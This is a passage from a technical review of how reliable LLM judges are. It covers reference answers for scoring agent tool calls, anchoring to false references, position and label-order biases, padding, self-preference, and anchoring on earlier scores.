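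Comparing the judges with one that gives every plan full marks helps explain the ceiling. Such a judge's alignment would equal the average score the program gave the agents, which was 88.9% on easy requests and about 75.5% on hard ones. Without the reference, the real judges did only a few points better. Their prompt told them to give full marks unless they found a clear violation, and they mostly gave full marks. Much of the steep fall in alignment therefore came from agents making more mistakes on vague requests while the judges kept awarding full marks.

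The results of changing the default score to 0.5 support this explanation for the weaker agents. Without the reference, alignment on hard requests rose by 5.6 points for the weakest agent and 4.1 for the next weakest, but by no more than 1 point for the other three.

### Two judges that did worse with the reference

Judges differ widely, which the overall averages don't show. The table covers the four open-weight agents, which Verma and colleagues used to calculate the effect of the reference. Changes are in percentage points.

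| Judge | Alignment without the reference | Alignment with it | Change | Change for sequence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 89.1% | +3.5 | +4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 88.6% | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6% | 85.8% | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.8% | 84.6% | −0.2 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | −8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 82.2% | −3.9 | −16.2 |
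| Full marks for everything | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0 | 0 |

With the reference, Gemini's alignment was lower than if it had given every plan full marks. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in its alignment when it saw the reference. On hard requests with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the 95% confidence interval was 83.9% to 85.2% without the reference and 81.6% to 82.7% with it. The decline for Gemini and GPT-5.4 came almost entirely from their sequence scores.

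Verma and colleagues attribute it to anchoring. They say the strongest judges take the reference's order as the standard and penalize plans that put the same steps in a different but equally good order. But their program penalizes such plans too. If the reference led a judge to lower A's sequence score from 1 to 0.5, the judge would agree with the program completely. Even a drop to 0 would leave its alignment on that part at 50%. Alignment suffers only if the judge deducts far more than the program, for example by giving 0 to a plan that the program scored 0.67.

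Their case studies show Gemini making the opposite mistake. In one, a user has cheese with a known amount of bacteria and asks for the growth rate, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life. The agent's plan left out the call for the shelf life, and the program gave it 0.67 for sequence. Gemini gave it 0.5 without the reference, citing a repeated call rather than the missing one. With the reference, Gemini gave it full marks and described the order as logical. Another case is the cloud-computing plan whose missing input Gemini overlooked.

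The researchers found 1,322 such plans among Gemini's verdicts on hard requests. But they searched specifically for plans that Gemini overrated only when it had the reference, so the count can't show whether Gemini was too lenient more often than too strict. A third case may not be an example of overrating at all. The plan contained both of the reference's tools and one extra, and the paper reports a coverage score of 0.67. But the paper's formula for coverage ignores extra tools and would give 1, the same score that Gemini gave with the reference.

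The published averages indicate the direction of the disagreement better, at least for easy requests. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the program's average score on these was 96.1%. A judge can overrate a plan only by as much as the program deducted, so overrating could explain at most 3.9 points of disagreement. With the reference, Gemini's disagreement with the program was 9.5 points. More than half of that must therefore have come from scores lower than the program's, and the same is true of GPT-5.4. Both judges were therefore mostly too strict on easy requests, even compared with a program that deducts for every swapped pair of calls.

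The prompts' wording may explain some of this. Verma and colleagues describe their two prompts as identical apart from the reference, but the printed versions have other differences. In the prompt with the reference, the judge has to check whether prerequisites come earlier in the plan. In the other, it has to check whether analysis comes before decisions and recommendations, and the instruction to give full marks by default is more strongly worded. A judge could give lower sequence scores with the reference simply because that prompt tells it to look for missing prerequisites.

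A stricter judge does better when many plans are wrong and worse when most are right, and the results fit this pattern. On the weakest agent's plans for hard requests, the reference raised Gemini's alignment from 70.8% to 73.4% and GPT-5.4's from 73.3% to 76.9%. On the same agent's plans for easy requests, it lowered both judges' alignment.

### A reference from the wrong task

Verma and colleagues tested for anchoring directly by replacing the reference with one from a different task that had the same shape of dependency graph. They ran this test on two judges and one agent, Llama-3.3-70B.

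| Judge | Requests | No reference | Correct reference | Another task's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medium | 92.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Medium | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The researchers conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever it contains, while QwQ reasons independently when the reference makes no sense. But a judge that scored plans against another task's reference would usually find none of the expected tools, so it would give scores near 0 and its alignment would collapse. Gemini's alignment didn't collapse, so it can't have been following the order of calls in that reference. If these figures are right, the presence of a reference affected Gemini's scores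 on medium and hard requests, but the reference's content did not. A change in the instructions that accompanied the reference would produce the same pattern.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its main results give Gemini an alignment of 82.2% on the same hard requests with the correct reference, rather than 78.9%, and QwQ 87.5% rather than 84.6%. If the main results are right, switching to the wrong reference lowered both judges' alignment by about three percentage points, and the reference's content did matter. To settle this, someone would have to repeat the test with the same instructions in every version of the prompt.

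These results also don't show that references generally harm strong judges. In Agent Planning Benchmark, a reference raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with human labels by more than 11 points. The prompt there described the reference as one valid solution among others. Verma and colleagues instead listed the expected calls at the end of their prompt without explaining how to use them.

### Prompt format, reasoning and agreement between judges

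The format of the prompt made more difference than the judge's other settings. Verma and colleagues compared a detailed prompt, which defines each of the four scores, with a short one that asks the judge to assess the plan in its own way. With Qwen3-32B as the judge and Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the detailed prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With QwQ-32B judging the weakest agent, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. Some of the gain was to be expected, because the detailed prompt tells the judge to ignore argument values, as the program does. A judge with the short prompt might deduct points for a wrong date, which would lower its alignment.

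Turning QwQ's step-by-step reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies, made a difference of at most 0.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for another. The scores are averages over thousands of plans, so they can stay almost the same even if many individual verdicts change.

The judges agreed with one another less when they had the reference. On average, two judges gave the same score in 92.6% of cases without it (kappa 0.56) and 79.1% with it (kappa 0.42). QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B agreed most, with a kappa of 0.61, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed least, with 0.23. In both pairs, about 95% of the disagreements involved a score of 0.5. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement without the reference to judges giving full marks by default. That explains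 the higher percentage better than the higher kappa, because kappa already corrects for one score being very common.

Shi, Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect when they tested judges of written answers. Average agreement between two judges rose from 76.6% without a reference to 81.4% with RefEval, the prompt that explains how to use one. The two experiments differ in task as well as prompt, but they show that a shared reference doesn't always reduce agreement between judges.

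Combining judges didn't help much with tool calls. With the reference, the average of all six judges' scores on hard requests only matched the best single judge. Prometheus 2, an open-weight model trained specifically for judging, never exceeded an alignment of 69% and did slightly worse with the reference than without it.

Verma and colleagues also compared the judges with human verdicts on 120 hard plans. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest alignment, at 79.4%, and Gemini had the lowest, at 68.0%. The annotators disagreed with only 35 of the program's 480 scores, so replacing those scores can change a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points. The reported changes for four of the six judges are larger than that, so the ranking by human verdicts is weak evidence about which judge is best.

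### Physics markers with a false solution

Giving judges a false reference tests anchoring more clearly than comparing their marks with and without a correct one. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the answers, which earned about 62% of the marks on average. Three people marked each answer, and the majority mark served as the standard.

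The models marked every answer three times, once without a solution, once with the correct solution and once with a false one. A language model made the false solutions by changing the correct solution in a small but obvious way, such as doubling the main number, reversing its sign or multiplying it by ten. The table shows the average error as a fraction of the marks available. The committee's mark is the average of the five models' marks.

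| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Every model graded better with the correct solution than with none, and much worse with the false one. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the models' average error with the false solution ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A model that always followed the false solution would have taken away nearly all the marks, giving an error close to 1, so the models followed it often but not always. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that people considered fully correct.

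The models were also doing roughly what Yeadon and colleagues had asked, which was to compare the answer with the solution and be strict, though they could give credit for a different method if it was clearly correct. The experiment shows that these models didn't reliably notice a wrong solution by themselves, but not whether they would have noticed it if asked to check.

The false solutions did less damage to the committee's ranking of the answers. The rank correlation between the committee's marks and the human ones, where 1 means the same order, was 0.85 without a solution, 0.89 with the correct one and 0.77 with the false one. Good answers lost marks but still tended to score higher than bad ones. Faulty references in an agent benchmark could similarly lower measured success rates a lot while changing the ranking of agents less, provided they affected all agents about equally.

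Even correct solutions didn't reduce every kind of error. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero. With the correct solution, they did so for only 2. But the number of answers that all five models wrongly gave zero rose from 9 to 12. The answers wrongly given zero were often estimates, rounded values or explanations in unusual words. One answer, for example, was 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. The counts are small, but they suggest that a reference helps a judge more in catching wrong answers than in recognizing correct ones that look different.

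The same study shows that reference material can reduce a judge's errors without improving its ability to tell good work from bad. For 55 sets of physics essays, general marking guidance barely changed the committee's average error of about 13 marks out of 100. Adding five example sets with their human marks cut the error to 3.2, but the rank correlation with human marks stayed close to zero in every condition. The examples seem to have shown the models what mark an essay usually gets, rather than what makes one essay better than another. The human markers hardly agreed on the order of the essays either, with an average correlation of 0.05, so there was little agreement for the models to reproduce.

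### Judges that reject the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite problem, in which judges ignore a false reference and rely on their own knowledge. They took questions with short factual answers from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a false one. Random replacements were other answers of the same type from the same dataset, so the reference for a question about a goalkeeper could name someone who had never played football. Plausible replacements were wrong answers that GPT-5 wrote to sound right, such as the name of a different goalkeeper.

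Thirteen judges then assessed two candidate answers against the false reference: the true answer and a false one that matches the reference. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as right if it follows the reference, so the judge should reject the true answer and accept the false one. The table shows how often six of the judges did so on the Natural Questions dataset. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100% in every column, and one that relied only on accurate knowledge would score 0%.

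| Judge | True answer rejected, random reference | Matching false answer accepted, random reference | True answer rejected, plausible reference | Matching false answer accepted, plausible reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 26.8% | 96.6% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.1% | 54.3% | 87.2% | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.6% | 74.9% | 73.4% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 88.7% | 50.6% | 83.7% | 96.0% |
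| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 83.6% | 98.2% | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 99.6% |

With random references, GPT-4o rejected most of the true answers, which contradicted the reference, and most of the false ones that matched it. In effect, it accepted an answer only if the reference and its own knowledge both supported it.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with the physics study. Yeadon and colleagues had markers grade correct answers against false solutions, and the markers often rejected the answers. GPT-4o did the same in 91.7% of cases in Lee and colleagues' study. The physics study had no wrong answers written to match the false solutions, so it couldn't show whether the markers would have accepted such answers. Yeadon and colleagues also treat following a false reference as a mistake, while Lee and colleagues treat it as the correct behaviour for a judge.

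### When a judge follows a false reference

The verdict depends heavily on how believable the reference is. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 54.3% of the false answers that matched a random reference and 98.4% of those that matched a plausible one. The false physics solutions kept the form of the correct ones and changed only a detail, so they were more like the plausible references than the random ones.

The judge's knowledge of the subject matters too. Lee and colleagues found that judges resisted false references most on basic science facts. With random references on these questions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the true answer only 23.1% of the time. Judges followed the reference more often on facts that change quickly. They also followed it more often when the false name was obscure than when it was famous, perhaps because they knew too little about an obscure person to rule the name out. Replacing the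 reference with an answer the judge itself had given had almost no effect. School physics is also science, but many of the questions in the physics study require a calculation, so the judge can't simply recall the answer.

The choice of model can matter more than both of these factors. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B followed even random references in most cases. Larger size alone didn't cause this, since some larger models followed the reference less often than smaller ones from the same family.

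Instructions had a more limited effect. On Natural Questions, switching from true to random references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37.3 points. Telling the model to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 22.5 points, and showing it examples reduced the loss to 33.3. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 40.3 points on Natural Questions and from 48.7 to 66.2 on the science questions. When the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, for example, the reference and the candidate both named an unrelated actor. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong, the answer should be Shere Khan, and the candidate had therefore failed. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning instead reduced the loss from 13.0 to 8.1 points.

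Nobody has varied all of these factors in one experiment, so their relative importance is uncertain. But a judge seems most likely to follow a false reference when the reference is believable, the judge can't easily produce the right answer itself, and the prompt requires a strict comparison. All three conditions often hold when a judge scores tool calls. For example, a judge can't recall the fare from Oslo to Rome on a particular day, so it has little basis for rejecting an outdated fare in the reference. This fits Ma and colleagues' experiment with tool arguments, in which a wrong value in the reference often misled the judges.

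An error in the reference's date would be easier to notice, because the judge can compare it with the request. Suppose the reference for Ana's email searched for flights on 4 May by mistake. A judge that followed it would wrongly pass C and fail A. A judge that behaved like GPT-4o would fail both, A for contradicting the reference and C for contradicting the request. This would still be unfair to A, but the benchmark's makers would be more likely to discover the error, since a task that every agent fails attracts attention.

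Whether the judge should follow the reference depends on why they disagree. It should follow an up-to-date reference when a fact has changed since its training, but not a reference that contains a mistake. A prompt that allows only "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judge no way to report the conflict. A third option, such as "the reference may be wrong", would let people check those cases, though it wouldn't help when the judge fails to detect the conflict.

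### References the judge writes itself

If a benchmark has no reference, the judge can solve the task first and use its own solution as the reference. This helped GPT-4 judge answers to the ten mathematics questions in the early chatbot experiment. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with eleven judges on 21 sets of questions covering mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge tests and open-ended conversation. Each judge had to decide whether answers from three weaker models were correct.

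Without a reference, the judges accepted too many answers. Averaged over all the questions, the share of answers that a judge called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Being able to solve a question also didn't help a judge much in grading someone else's answer to it. Lin and colleagues measured this with the partial correlation between the two abilities, controlling for whether the answer being judged was correct. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset.

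When the judge had its own answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations. This makes it easier to choose a judge, because a model's score on a set of questions then better predicts how well it will judge answers to them. But a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better judging, and it also means that the judge is more likely to go wrong on questions it can't solve. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ on other datasets.

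The effect on a benchmark's results can be large. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks, and the judge solves 70% and passes only answers that match its own. If the two models fail independently and never give the same wrong answer, the judge will pass 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the agent's answers, which is 18 points below the agent's true score. In practice, both models are likely to fail on the same difficult tasks, so the judge would reject fewer correct answers. But if they also give the same wrong answers, the judge will pass those too.

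On written answers, Shi, Liu and colleagues' open-weight judges were only about a point more accurate when they used references the judges had written themselves. Accuracy reached 74.6% when the judges also listed beforehand what a good answer to each instruction should contain. This was still 4.5 points lower than with GPT-4o's references and the RefEval prompt.

For Ana's email, a judge without tools could write a sensible list of calls but couldn't fill in the fare. If it overlooked the word "direct" in the request, it could pass an agent that made the same mistake and might fail one that added `direct=True`. A person could review the judge's reference before scoring and correct it once for all the agents.

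## Position effects and other biases

Rearranging a judge's prompt can change the verdict even when the content stays the same. These position effects can come from the order of two candidates in a pairwise comparison, the order of the reference and the candidate, the order of criteria and score labels, or the location of an error in a long trajectory. Researchers have often measured the effect of swapping two candidates. They have paid much less attention to the positions of the reference and the errors, which matter more to a benchmark that scores single runs against a reference.

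### Swapping two solutions

To measure the effect in pairwise judging, researchers show the judge every pair twice, once in each order. *BabelJudge* calculates two figures from the results. Order consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the same solution both times. The position gap shows which way the judge leans:

position gap = success rate with the better solution first − success rate with it second

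Suppose a judge compares ten correct trajectories with damaged copies. One pair is the reference for Ana's email and a copy with C's wrong date.

| What the judge chose in the two orders | Pairs | Correct one first | Correct one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct trajectory both times | 6 | Right | Right |
| The damaged copy both times | 1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Whichever came first | 2 | Right | Wrong |
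| Whichever came second | 1 | Wrong | Right |

The judge kept its choice in 7 of 10 pairs when the order was swapped, so its order consistency is 70%. It was right 8 times with the correct trajectory first and 7 times with it second, a position gap of 10 points. If it had always chosen the first trajectory in the three inconsistent pairs, the gap would be 30 points and the consistency would still be 70%. The gap can also be near zero when many verdicts are inconsistent, because preferences for the first and second positions cancel out.

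*BabelJudge* applies these measures to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using ordinary texts in four languages. For each language, a program damaged ten reference texts in five ways and at two strengths, which made 100 pairs. The prompt didn't tell the judge which text was the reference. The judge kept its verdict after a swap on 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili ones. If it never declared a tie, the published figures imply these results:

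| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Reference chosen both times | 63 | 40 |
| Damaged copy chosen both times | 0 | 8 |
| Whichever came first | 22 | 22 |
| Whichever came second | 15 | 30 |
| Position gap | +7 points | −8 points |

The paper compares the Swahili verdicts to coin flips. A judge that chose at random would keep its verdict about half the time, but it would choose the reference twice in only 25% of pairs, not the 40% observed. These results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a description of judges in general, because they come from one small judge and ten texts per language, and another ten texts could give quite different figures.

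Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models released up to April 2026, with built-in reasoning turned off. They measured changed verdicts for 16 of them. After a swap, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on chat answers and 17% on harder questions with objectively correct answers. On the chat answers, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first position almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from half, which would be a position gap of about 38 points without ties. Even a recent and capable model can have a noticeable lean, since GPT-5.4 was 8 points from half.

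On other tasks, judges changed more of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Four judges of summaries changed 24% to 53% of their verdicts in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). Eight judges of advertising in chatbot answers changed 31% on average in *LLMAdBench* (2026). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the older GPT-4o-mini changed 79% on one set of long texts. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) reports that the order changed judges' performance by up to 14% when they compared a right and a wrong answer to a coding task.

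Random variation between runs doesn't explain these changes. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave four small judges the same 100 pairs again. Repeating the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47 of the 100. For a judge of image edits, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) found reversals in 61% of swapped pairs and 10.5% of pairs repeated in the same order.

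A model's position bias can change direction from one task to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged pairs of summaries in both orders, and in 794 of the 908 cases where the swap changed its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second. But Norman and colleagues found the same model only 4 points from an even split on chat answers. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts favored the first text 97% of the time on school reading passages and 3% of the time on student essays. Developers therefore need to measure position bias on their own tasks.

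Brocai and Becker also argue that many changed verdicts do little harm. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the pairs that teachers had rated most alike and 96% of those they had rated furthest apart. A wrong choice between two nearly equal texts hardly affects a ranking. Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts, but its ranking matched the teachers' almost as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%.

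This argument may not carry over to tool calls. The reference and candidate C look nearly identical, but only one is correct. If a judge is inconsistent on pairs that look alike, some of its most important verdicts could be inconsistent.

There is little evidence on whether giving the judge a reference reduces position effects. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 a reference and two candidates. Swapping the candidates changed at most 4% of verdicts. But one candidate in each pair was an exact copy of the reference, which made the choice easy, and Zhang didn't run the same test without a reference.

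### What swapping and averaging leave behind

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues introduced a rule that declares a winner only if both verdicts agree and otherwise records a tie, as the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) explains. A benchmark can also average the two verdicts. For testing judges, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses "consistent accuracy", which counts a judge as right on a pair only if it is right in both orders. The method makes a large difference to BabelJudge's results:

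| Method | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders | 81.5% right | 66% right |
| Right only if right in both orders | 63% right | 40% right |
| Agreed verdicts only | 100% right, on 63 pairs | 83% right, on 48 pairs |

Averaging the scores from both orders removes the advantage of a favorable position, because each solution appears in both positions. But when the judge's choice changes with the order, each solution gets half a point, so the average doesn't show which is better. Averaging also can't correct errors that don't depend on order, such as the eight Swahili pairs in which the judge chose the damaged copy both times.

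Keeping only the verdicts that agree in both orders makes the judge look most accurate, but leaves 37% of the English pairs and 52% of the Swahili pairs undecided. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes this as filtering the instability rather than resolving it. The undecided pairs also tend to be the hard ones. In Shaik and colleagues' study, the judges' original verdicts were right 60% to 69% of the time when swapping the order didn't change them, and only 47% to 51% of the time when it did.

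Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid some of the second judgments by predicting which verdicts would change when the order was swapped. They used a simple classifier based on the judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would change and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to change 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. The method requires access to the judge's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

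Consistency rates are harder to compare between studies when judges can declare ties. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, a tie in both orders counts as consistent, and a tie in only one order counts as a disagreement but not a reversal. A judge could therefore score as highly consistent by calling almost everything a tie. Consistency rates are more informative when reported with the share of pairs that produced a winner.

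### The order of the reference and the candidate

A pointwise judge scores one candidate at a time, but the candidate can come before or after the reference in the prompt. None of these studies tests whether that order matters, and developers haven't settled on one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) puts the reference first, while *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) puts the candidate first, even though both papers adapted their prompts from those of Prometheus, a family of judge models.

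The closest evidence comes from prompts with several reference answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that changing the order of the references affected most of the smaller judges but not the larger ones. Large judges may still be affected by the order of a reference and a candidate.

A benchmark's makers could test this by scoring the same runs with both versions of the prompt. If the success rate changed from 60% to 65%, they would know that the order matters, but they would need human verdicts on the runs whose scores changed to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

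### The order of criteria and score labels

A judge can favor a score because of its position in the scale's list of options. Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight judges on a five-point scale, rotating the score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would have chosen each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 27.8% of the time, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

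Five of the six judges showed this bias more strongly with two options than with three or five. This could matter for agent benchmarks, because their judges often choose between pass and fail.

A reference answer may have reduced position bias in some cases. Two of Xu and colleagues' four datasets included a reference answer in the prompt, and on those Gemma-3-27B chose the last position only 25% to 26% of the time. But those two datasets contained chat answers, while the other two contained stories and summaries, so the type of text could explain the difference. GPT-OSS-20B's position bias was about as strong on one of the datasets with references as on the two without.

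When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also matters. In Xu and colleagues' most extreme case, a criterion's average score varied by 0.80 points on the five-point scale, depending on its place in the list. The judges in AgentJudgeBench give their four scores in one reply, so the order of the criteria could affect those scores too. Google recommends a separate judge for each criterion, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. This would remove the effect of order, but four criteria would need four calls.

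Averaging a judge's scores over different orders of the score options improved agreement with human scores for judges with a strong position bias. Xu and colleagues found that three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

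Li, Dou and colleagues also listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. This changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and up to 46% of those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the digits with Roman numerals changed 16% to 23% of GPT-4o's scores. Most of GPT-4o's changes were by a single point, and its correlation with human scores stayed about the same. GPT-4o therefore judged about as well after these changes, but it is risky to compare scores from two versions of a prompt.

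The same researchers also varied the score attached to a reference answer. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write answers deserving 1, 2, 3 or 4 points and gave the judge one of these, with its score, as the reference. Three of the five judges then tended to give other answers a similar score. A reference worth the full 5 points didn't have this effect and generally led to the closest agreement with human scores. Adding this reference changed 35% to 49% of scores, more than most of the other changes did, so changed scores aren't necessarily worse.

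These results support using only reference solutions that earn full marks, as most agent benchmarks do. Adding candidate B to the prompt as an example of a solution worth 2 out of 5 could pull the scores of unrelated candidates toward 2.

### Errors early and late in a trajectory

None of these studies measures whether a judge is more likely to miss an error in the middle of a long trajectory than at its start or end. There is some reason to expect this, because earlier work cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that language models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of their input.

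A fair test of position effects would have to separate an error's position from its consequences. If an agent looks up fares for the wrong date at step 3 of 40, the wrong fare may reappear in ten later steps, giving the judge more chances to notice it. The same mistake at step 39 can affect only one later step. Researchers could insert an error with no later effects, such as a message to the wrong person, at different points in the same run and compare how often the judge catches it, with and without a reference. A reference might help by showing what should happen at each step, but this too is untested.

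### Length and padding

Judges can also prefer longer solutions, though this seems to have become a smaller problem for written answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship. They warn that they used only one prompt, and a correlation across ordinary answers doesn't show how a judge treats deliberate padding.

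*BabelJudge* tests padding by adding repeated sentences to a copy of the reference. Qwen2.5-7B preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones.

Zhang tested padding by adding a sentence to candidate answers, with a reference in the judge's prompt. This changed 0% to 10% of verdicts in sets of 40 or 50 answers. Replacing the reference with one for a different question had a much larger effect on one of the two datasets, changing 34% to 50% of verdicts. However, the padding was easy to dismiss because its wording identified it as stylistic filler. Zhang also didn't test the same padding without a reference, so the experiment can't show whether the reference made the judges less susceptible to it.

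For agents, the equivalent of padding is a run with unnecessary steps. Suppose an agent looks up Rome's weather three times before sending Ana a correct email. A judge might score the run higher because the repetition looks thorough. A reference in the prompt would show that one lookup is enough, but the judge might then fail a run that was only inefficient. Adding a reference could therefore replace a bias toward long runs with a bias against them. Nobody appears to have measured either effect on tool calls.

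### A preference for related models

A judge may overrate solutions written by its own model or a related one. Google's guidance warns of this and suggests scoring each output with at least two different models. Xu and colleagues cite one possible explanation from earlier research: language models rate text higher when it is more predictable to them, and a model's own text usually is. A judge could also pass an agent's mistakes because it shares them, even if it has no bias toward the agent's style.

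A correct reference should help most with mistakes that the judge and the candidate share, since it shows the judge an answer it wouldn't have produced. The available evidence is too weak to confirm this. Badshah and Sajjad used the same three models as candidates and judges, with a reference answer in every prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts on its own answers agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.78 for Mistral 7B's verdicts on the same answers. The figures are close, but they come from 100 questions, and kappa doesn't show whether Llama's errors favored its own answers.

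In Agent Planning Benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro used reference plans to judge its own plans and those of eleven other models. Sun and colleagues report that it passed 71.3% of its own complete plans and 74.5% of GPT-5's. It therefore didn't give its own plans the highest pass rate, but it could still have overrated them by a few points. To measure that, researchers would need human verdicts on the same plans. To find out whether the references make a difference, they would also have to run the judge without them.

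### Earlier scores

Some systems let an agent revise its work after a failed attempt and then judge it again. If the prompt includes the first score, the new verdict may no longer be independent. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this kind of anchoring with eight judges and 20 texts, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance, under three conditions:

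1. The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria.
2. It also said that the answer was a revision.
3. It also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to just under 4.

The text never changed, so the earlier score contained no information about its quality. The researchers made 192,000 calls, and about 185,000 returned usable scores. The table compares the third condition with the first for some of the judges.

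| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition, and only Llama-3.1-8B's change was indistinguishable from zero. Scores dropped by an average of 0.05 points on code reviews and about 0.3 on each of the other types of text. The earlier score may not account for the whole drop, because the third condition also added an attempt number. The experiment also doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one.

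The size of the earlier score mattered only in some cases. On one story, GPT-4.1's scores fell from 5.00 to an average of 4.36, almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

The researchers tested two remedies on that summary, and neither reduced the drop. It was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 when the judge had to reason step by step, and 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard earlier scores. The warning worked better in a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three compliance categories. On 219 messages, showing the judge a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the judge saw the wrong label.

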